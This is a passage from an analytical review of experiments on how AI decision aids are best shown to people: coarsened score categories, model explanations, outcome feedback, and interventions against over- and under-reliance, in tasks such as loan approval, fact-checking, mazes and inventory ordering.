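Coarsening can also help people who underreact. In an example from Whitmeyer, acting gains 20 or loses 30, so it is again worthwhile only when the chance of gaining is above 60%. The true chance is 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, each equally often, but the person moves only halfway from 50% towards the figure shown. At 62.5% they believe 56.25% and wrongly hold back. They act only at 87.5% and earn 4.58 on average. If the display merges the top two figures into one category of 75%, the stronger cases raise the person's belief in the moderate ones to 62.5%, so they act in both and earn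 5 on average, the most anyone could earn.

### The theory of calibrated coarsening

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, work out where to put the cut-off when a person must choose between two actions, such as approving or refusing a loan. They assume that people treat a higher score as better news, and that someone who sees only a category forms a belief that is some average of the beliefs they would have held at each score in it. They don't assume that people have any particular bias.

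Suppose first that the designer knows the user's opinion of the case before the user sees the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the user would misuse the full score, a two-category message with the right cut-off always does better than showing the full score. The message works by grouping scores at which the user would choose wrongly with neighbouring scores at which the user would choose correctly.

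In practice the designer rarely knows the user's opinion and has to set one cut-off for everybody. Moving the cut-off changes both which cases get a favourable message and which users are willing to follow the message. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is close to the one an ideal decision-maker would use with the score alone if small shifts in the cut-off hardly change who follows the message, and if those who follow it see much the same kinds of case as everyone else.

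A designer can use this to decide where to put a single cut-off, but showing two categories won't necessarily work better than showing the full score. Some users would have correctly combined the score with their own knowledge, and they lose useful detail.

### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 60 simplified versions of real applications, ten of them for practice, and earned 10 cents for approving a loan the applicant had repaid on time or refusing one the applicant had not. The AI, a statistical model trained on about 300,000 applicants, had all the information the specialists had and more.

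Every specialist reviewed ten applications with each of five displays, in random order. One display showed no AI output, one showed the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and three showed only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals carried the same penalty, so in theory 50% was the best cut-off.

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
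| With the full score | 69.8% |
| With a cut-off at 30% | 68.8% |
| With a cut-off at 50% | 73.8% |
| With a cut-off at 70% | 66.6% |
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Always following the AI | 82% |

The 50% cut-off beat the full score by 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, and beat having no AI by 6.0 points. After adjusting for differences between the applications, the gains were 2.9 and 5.7 points. The full score was not significantly better than no AI.

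Dreyfuss and Hoong say in one place that the 50% cut-off closed 40% of the gap between the full score and the AI's own accuracy, but by their figures, it closed about a third. They also say it closed more than half of the gap between no AI and the AI alone, but by their figures, it closed about 42%.

The specialists' main mistake was giving too much weight to their own judgement, so the experiment resembles Whitmeyer's underreaction example. The two-category message led them to follow the AI more often, mostly by approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused. Because the message corrected under-reliance, the experiment does not show that coarsening protects people from following a model's bad estimates.

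The specialists could not improve on the AI's advice and would have done best by following it. Any display that made them follow it more often would have helped, perhaps including a persuasive explanation. A message beginning "Yes" or "No" also reads like a recommendation, whereas a score of 56% leaves the specialist to work out what to do. Testing a display with both the score and the message would show whether people benefited from seeing less detail or from getting clearer advice.

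Specialists decided about 7% faster with the 50% cut-off than with the full score, taking around 43 seconds per application. When they could choose a display, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a two-category message and 35 chose no AI.

Men gained 4.8 points from replacing the score with the 50% cut-off, and women gained 1.4. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated a personal cut-off for each specialist and predicted that using these would add another 2.5 points. Each estimate relied on only ten decisions per display, and picking the cut-off that looks best for each person can overstate the gain (the optimizer's curse), although their statistical model shrinks the estimates. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a test of personal cut-offs with 200 to 300 loan specialists, titled *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. The registration, last updated in May 2025, gives no results.

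### A fact-checking experiment with no gain from coarsening

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, got a different result when they asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true. They first showed 1,501 people an AI's full score and measured $V(x)$, the share of correct answers when the AI gave a statement a probability $x$ of being true. If accuracy depends only on the probability that the display conveys, the shape of this curve shows whether merging scores will help. Merging two equally common scores helps only if

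$$V\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right)>\frac{V(x_1)+V(x_2)}{2}.$$

This can't happen where the curve bends upwards, as it roughly did here. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that the full score would be the best display. They expected three categories to do almost as well, because three straight lines fitted the curve closely. About 2,000 new participants then tried five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
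|---|---|
| No AI | 68.9% |
| Full score | 72.3% |
| Three categories | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its score on the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see no score on the rest | 74.7% |

The difference between showing three categories and showing the full score could easily be chance, and the data rule out a gain as large as the loan specialists' 4 points. Like the loan specialists, participants gave the AI too little weight, so underreaction alone doesn't ensure that coarsening will help.

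The results may differ because these participants could look things up and sometimes knew more than the AI, so the detail in its score helped them decide when to trust their own research. The wording may also explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues expressed each category as a probability, such as 24%, 57% or 81%, to avoid effects of phrasing. If the loan specialists gained mainly from being told "Yes" or "No", these categories would not produce the same gain. The studies also differed in their participants and number of categories, so comparing them can't establish why the results differ.

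### Different things to withhold

The phrase "showing less" covers several changes with different effects on someone who uses information perfectly:

| What the designer withholds | Effect on an ideal user | Harm it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's workings | None, if she has the inputs and the estimate and knows how they relate to the outcome | Overload, persuasion, misreading |
| Detail in the output | None if the categories suit her decision, otherwise a loss | Over- or underreaction to scores |
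| The advice | None if she sees everything the model uses, otherwise usually a loss | Following wrong advice, making less effort |
| Facts about the case | A loss if they would change her decision | Overload |
| Facts about the model's quality | A loss if she no longer knows how far to follow it | Misuse of accuracy figures |

The first row comes from Guo and colleagues' proof that explanations are useless to an ideal reasoner. They also prove that such a reasoner doesn't need the prediction itself if she can see all the model's inputs. Real people can't calculate a neural network's output in their heads, so withholding the prediction would hurt them far more than this result suggests.

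The proof also assumes that the reasoner already knows how inputs and estimates relate to outcomes. A real buyer may not know that the website's model ignores rust, and she would learn this from a table of its weights. Seeing the model's workings can therefore give her information that the ideal reasoner already has.

Hiding facts about the case does much more harm. In Guo and colleagues' example with hospital records and chest X-rays, perfect use of the patient's data would raise the score by about 25% over knowing only how common the disease was. Without the patient's data, explanations such as SHAP values provided only a small part of that gain. Removing facts might make a crowded screen easier to use, but the designer has to know which facts matter.

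Withholding advice helps when the advice is bad. In the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points without stakes and about 16 with them. It also made people more confident and less likely to withhold judgement. Such a large drop suggests that the advice was often wrong, so the result is weak evidence about an aid that is usually right.

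Even good advice can reduce people's effort. Fact-checkers who saw the AI's full score used outside sources less and spent less time than those with no AI, with differences of roughly 10%, but they were still more accurate. Once the AI was deciding the confident cases alone, though, hiding its score on the remaining cases barely reduced accuracy.

Information about a model's quality is different again, because it tells the user how much weight to give the output. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, let people hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system's quality depended on its accuracy and the quality of its data. Participants who saw only the accuracy were much better at avoiding poor systems than those who saw neither measure, and they made better decisions overall except when most of the systems were poor.

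Another group saw both measures in the condition with the most poor systems. This full information helped them avoid the poor systems, but they still handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision.

### The costs of showing less

A coarsened display suits one decision. In the earlier example, a second dealer might gain £200 on a good car and lose only £200 on a bad one. This dealer should buy whenever the chance that a car is good is above 50%. A display that shows only whether the score is above 60% would group the 100 cars at 56% with the bad ones, and cost this dealer £2,400.

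A more serious problem arises when the categories don't measure what matters for the decision. Humpherys (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, criticises medical AI that reports only the most likely label. Radiologists sort breast images into standard categories, and "probably benign" means a cancer risk of no more than 2%. Suppose a model gives an image an 80% chance of belonging in that category, where the risk is 1%, and a 20% chance of belonging in a suspicious category, where it is 30%. If the category captures everything in the image that bears on cancer, the patient's risk is

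$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 30\%=6.8\%.$$

The most likely label is "probably benign", but the risk is more than three times the limit for that label. A doctor who sees only the label might postpone a biopsy that the patient needs. Dreyfuss and Hoong's method avoids this mistake because its cut-off applies to the chance of the outcome itself.

Users may also learn less from broad categories. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model, another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category.

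The group shown the original probabilities became better at judging how sure to be, with their calibration error falling from about 0.06 to 0.04, but the groups shown categories or corrected probabilities did not. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The experiment measured judgement without the AI, so it doesn't show which display leads to the best decisions while people are using the aid.

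Hiding a model's workings makes its errors harder to trace. For example, a black-box display would have hidden the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. Erlei and colleagues also cite research in which transparent models helped users find and correct biased or mislabelled data.

People affected by a decision also find it harder to contest. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that lenders who rely on black-box algorithms struggle to explain, defend or audit their decisions when regulators or applicants challenge them. They cite a class action alleging that Wells Fargo's credit-scoring algorithm broke fair-lending laws. European data-protection law gives people rights to an explanation and to human intervention in automated decisions.

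A designer can answer much of this objection by showing different people different things. A loan officer might see only two categories while auditors see the full scores and shape graphs, and a refused applicant could receive an explanation afterwards. But this doesn't help the officer spot an error before making the decision.

Users with a black-box display also have to guess how the model will handle an unusual case, and they may expect too much of it, as they apparently did in the apartment experiments. A short statement of what the model leaves out can prevent some of these mistakes without graphs. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who knew that the AI lacked one of their ratings followed it less, even when they saw none of its reasoning.

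Users of the apartment model needed to be told that every bathroom adds the same amount to its estimate. A list of missing inputs would not have been enough, because the model did count bathrooms. The designer could write that explanation only after discovering the problem.

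## When displays help, have no effect, or drive users away from good advice

A user who doubts an estimate on a black-box display can only accept it or work out the answer from scratch. A transparent display also lets the user check how the model reached the estimate, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, tracing a marked route through a large maze takes seconds, while finding it can take minutes. If a display makes a model's mistakes this easy to spot, people should catch more of them than with a black box.

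### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used this idea to explain over-reliance in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. They suppose that people weigh effort against reward, perhaps without realising it, when they decide whether to follow an AI's answer, check it, or do the task alone. In their account, people follow wrong advice when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

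The account is verbal, but a simple version in symbols shows what it predicts. Suppose a right answer is worth $B$ to the user, the AI is right with probability $\mu$, and checking takes effort $c$ and always reveals the right answer. Following the AI pays $\mu B$ on average and checking pays $B-c$, so checking is worthwhile when $c<(1-\mu)B$. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to do the whole task, which takes effort $d$. An explanation therefore changes what the user does only if

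$$c<(1-\mu)B<d.$$

If the task is easy, $d$ is small and people check even without an explanation. An explanation that is as hard to follow as the task doesn't get people to check, because $c$ is too large.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants said which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by marking a route on the maze, and when the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

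| Change | Effect on following wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Marking the route on a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Marking the route on a large maze | Less |
| Giving the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of marking it | More, about as much as with no explanation |
| Turning the marked route blue once it crosses a wall | Nobody followed a wrong answer |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | Less |

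People seem to value explanations most when they save the most work. In the last study, people could give up some pay to get the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a marked route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a marked route than for a written one.

The blue route is weaker evidence than the ordinary marked route. Only 15 people saw the blue route, and a system that can detect where its own route crosses a wall could correct the answer itself. With the ordinary marked route, people had to find the crossing themselves.

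A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because the marked route is a complete argument for the answer and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that SHAP values give only a rough idea of a model's behaviour and may not reveal whether a prediction is right. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* points out that few existing methods produce explanations much easier to check than the task itself.

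### Easy and hard decisions

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested an explanation closer to a model graph. It asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw coloured highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

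$$d_T=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}.$$

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people's answers are spread evenly across the five professions. A biography scores 0.5 when 60% of people agree.

On the easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people without them. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights agreed with wrong answers slightly more often. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement ($p=0.039$) but not for accuracy ($p=0.118$). The evidence is weaker than the $p$-value for agreement suggests, because the results rest on only 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but apparently not for differences between biographies other than difficulty.

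Explanations helped on hard tasks in the maze studies and on easy ones here, but the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve but has one clear answer, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but fits several professions. If someone both teaches at a university and treats patients, highlighting the word "university" doesn't settle whether to call them a professor or a physician. In the simple model above, a check always reveals the right answer, but no amount of checking the highlights will reveal it for a biography like this.

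Users of model graphs usually need some knowledge of the task to judge what a graph shows. A car buyer can compare a £1,500 bar for low mileage with her own estimate only if she already has some idea of what low mileage is worth. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which charts of each input's contribution improved people's reliance on the model in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew little about.

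This limits the benefit, because people need the least help with decisions they find easy. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as removing clear violations from a website. An explanation could help a tired or hurried supervisor notice an obvious mistake.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues object that information can help without letting people verify the answer. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable is the same for every case, so it can't show which estimates are wrong, but it may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. A shape graph could help in the same way if it shows a dealer that the model has hardly any data on old cars.

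### Experiments that found little or no effect

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested real GAM graphs. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from six facts, such as the temperature and the time of day. Half the participants saw the model's six shape graphs before they started. Everyone learned that the model's average error was about 80 bikes.

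The researchers also varied how much control people had. Two of the three groups had to decide at the outset whether to use the model's estimates for all 20 predictions. One of these groups then had to accept the estimates unchanged, and the other could alter each by up to 50 bikes. The third group saw every estimate and could change it freely. The average errors, in bikes, were:

| Changes allowed | With graphs | Without graphs |
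|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| All participants | 108.75 | 115.90 |

People with graphs did slightly better in every row, but the overall difference could be due to chance. An analysis that allowed for the three levels of control gave $p=0.09$. A one-sided test comparing the overall averages gave $p=0.11$, and a two-sided test would give about 0.22. The data are compatible with anything from graphs raising the average error by about 4 bikes to lowering it by about 19. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect such a small effect reliably.

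Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from better use of the model's estimates. In the first two groups, people who declined the model never saw its estimates, but those with graphs had already seen how temperature and time of day affect demand, which could have improved their own predictions. In the third group, where everyone saw the estimates, the gap was 6.1 bikes with a standard error of about 5.

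Showing people the graphs also had little effect on whether they chose to use the model. Among participants who had to make that choice, 63.9% chose the model after seeing the graphs, compared with 60.2% without them. Letting participants adjust the model's estimates by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

Participants saw the graphs before the task, so they could not use them to check a particular estimate that looked wrong. The researchers also report only average errors, which could hide a gain in accuracy for ordinary hours and a loss for unusual ones.

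In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) also found no clear benefit from showing an explanation beside each prediction. They had 300 people judge either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third of them had no AI, a third saw its prediction, and a third also saw a rule that was enough to produce that prediction. Each person made 50 judgements and learned the right answer after each one.

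On the income task, people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than those who didn't, but adding the rules made no detectable difference ($p=0.28$). On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the rules clearly helped. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the rules did not detectably change this either. Alufaisan and colleagues say that low statistical power doesn't explain the result, but they chose their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

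Telling people how each case turned out may change their behaviour more than showing them the model's workings. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date, then revised their estimate after seeing an AI's. Some saw bar charts of which inputs mattered, either overall or for that couple. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on the date.

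Feedback raised the weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by only 0.09 to 0.15, and this result depended on how the researchers handled cases where people already nearly agreed with the AI. The charts did not detectably reduce errors. Feedback reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance.

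Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Ahn and colleagues found that people tended to go against the AI after a case where following it had made them less accurate. A single case is weak evidence of how good an AI's probability estimates are. If the chance of a second date is 70%, about three in ten such couples will not have one, and a participant who sees this happen may wrongly conclude that the estimate was bad.

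None of these experiments shows that the effect of explanations is exactly zero, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a small gain. Average effects near zero could also result if the same display helps some users check the model and leads others to trust it too much.

### Departing from a better model

A display can also make decisions worse by giving users too much confidence in their own judgement. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, had participants run an imaginary bread shop. Each day they decided how many loaves to order before knowing demand. For 30 rounds, most then saw an AI's recommendation and either adopted it or kept their own figure.

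| What participants learned about the AI | How often they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates each recommendation, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside their own | 48.2% |

Only 52 of the 609 participants, some of whom worked without AI, earned more than the AI did, and people could have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. Yet those who learned both why and how it worked followed it almost 10 percentage points less often than those who got only general information ($p=0.015$). The drop for the step-by-step explanation alone was smaller and could be due to chance ($p=0.074$).

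Altintas and colleagues attribute this to "computational overconfidence". Participants who saw the steps could work out the recommendation themselves, and some then thought they could find a more profitable order. The researchers inferred this from participants' comments and did not measure confidence. The trust ratings partly support this explanation, because people who saw both explanations trusted the AI about as much as those who saw only general information (4.33 against 4.09 out of 7). They seem to have followed it less without thinking worse of it. But participants may also have found the simple calculation too crude for the job, and the experiment can't rule this out.

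The task made such overconfidence hard to correct. Even the best order usually turns out too high or too low, because demand varies from day to day. A participant who ordered 520 loaves against the AI's 500, on a day when customers wanted 530, would feel vindicated even if 500 was the better order on average. Showing the AI's running profit, which should have helped, raised participants' trust in the AI, but they followed it only 3 points more often than people given only general information, a difference that could easily be chance.

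Altintas and colleagues also describe a field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues at a retailer that was replacing its stock-ordering system. Managers followed the new system, a neural network they couldn't inspect, more often than the old one, which used a weighted average of past sales that they could understand. In interviews, managers said they used their knowledge of how the old system worked to confirm opinions they already held. But the two systems made different recommendations, so the difference in use may not be due to transparency alone.

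This failure is under-reliance, and its remedy is the opposite of the remedy for over-reliance. An experiment that looks only at wrong advice can even mistake it for an improvement. Suppose a model is right about 80 cases in 100 and a user always decides correctly when departing from a wrong recommendation and incorrectly when departing from a right one. A display makes the user follow the model 80% of the time instead of 90%, whether or not it is right:

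| | Right decisions where the model is right (80 cases) | Right decisions where the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of the time | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Follows 80% of the time | 64 | 4 | 68 |

The user catches twice as many of the model's mistakes but makes six fewer right decisions. The same display can lead users to reject good advice and to accept bad advice, as showing the model's weights did on ordinary and unusual flats in the first apartment experiment.

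### Remedies that keep the display

One remedy is to make people think before they can act on the AI's advice, for example by making them wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the results, people followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed right advice less often, and their overall performance did not clearly improve. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its display by customer satisfaction would tend to pick a less effective one.

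Another way to make people think is to give them a partial explanation and leave the rest of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two studies, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. As with the maze, people can check suggestions in both tasks without special knowledge, so partial explanations may work less well for a model of house prices.

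Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, intervened only when people trusted the AI highly, to try to keep them from rejecting good advice. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had first disagreed with, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

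Whenever trust was above 8, one group saw a counter-explanation, a short text giving one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. In these high-trust rounds, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower than in a group without the texts, depending on the task and the AI. The combined rate of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice was also 19% to 36% lower, so any increase in rejected good advice was smaller than the reduction in over-reliance. Showing counter-explanations in every round worked less well, and with an overconfident AI it left high-trust users worse off than showing none.

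A forced 10-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy on the science questions. The pause is short for a single decision, but a loan officer who takes about 43 seconds per application, as the specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did, would take almost a quarter longer on every application with a pause.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the reverse approach. When trust was below 5, they showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer and made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. This reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%. Showing the supporting explanation in every round made the doctors less accurate than showing none. An explanation may therefore help a sceptical user and harm a trusting one, and averaging over both would hide the difference.

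These results are promising but probably overstate what a real system could achieve. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public, and the accuracy gains apply only to rounds in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but not to high or low trust. Explanations in earlier rounds could affect whose trust was high later, so the people in high-trust rounds may not be comparable across groups.

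A real system would also need to estimate its user's trust. Participants rated their trust after every round, which would annoy people in daily use. The researchers could not predict very high or low trust well enough from behaviour alone. The ratings also depended on participants learning the right answer immediately, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

These explanations were all text, but a designer could instead draw a language model's rationale as a graph that links each claim to the claims supporting it. If explanations help by making advice easier to check, a graph would help when readers could find a bad step faster in it than in the text. It would not help them judge whether the starting claims are true, and the time spent learning to read it would reduce the benefit. A tidy graph might also make a weak argument look more rigorous, just as a simple points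 score led people to rely on a model more.

### What decides whether a display helps

A display that makes people question a model helps only if they correct enough extra mistakes to outweigh the good advice they reject. By the same break-even calculation as for the medical students, users of a model that is wrong 20% of the time must correct an extra 4 percentage points of its wrong advice for every extra point of its right advice that they replace with a wrong answer. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, they must correct an extra 19 points, so a display for a more accurate model must direct people's doubts more precisely at the wrong advice.

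People seem to use explanations differently depending on how accurate the model is. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), explanations that showed how much each input mattered lowered agreement with the AI in the low-accuracy group but had little influence in the high-accuracy group. Designers would want roughly this pattern, but an effect that is significant in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

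People can direct their doubts more precisely when an estimate is easy to check and when they know more. The maze studies provide good evidence for the first condition, but few decision aids involve a similar task. The evidence on knowledge is weaker, and greater ability doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), high-ability participants changed how they relied on the AI according to the explanation and the complexity of the case, but their accuracy hardly improved. Capable users make fewer mistakes for an aid to correct, and they may also be more inclined to overrule a model that is better than they are.

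The rarer unusual cases are, the less reason people have to look for them. By the earlier formula, a check is worth at most $(1-\mu)B$. If a model misprices one flat in 100, each check is worth a twentieth as much as it would be if the model mispriced one in five. Someone who has seen fifty good estimates in a row may sensibly stop studying the graphs, and then miss the flat with three bathrooms. A warning on unusual cases can change this even if most warnings are false alarms. If it flags five flats in every 100 and the mispriced one is always among them, checking any one of those five is worth twenty times as much as checking a flat chosen at random.
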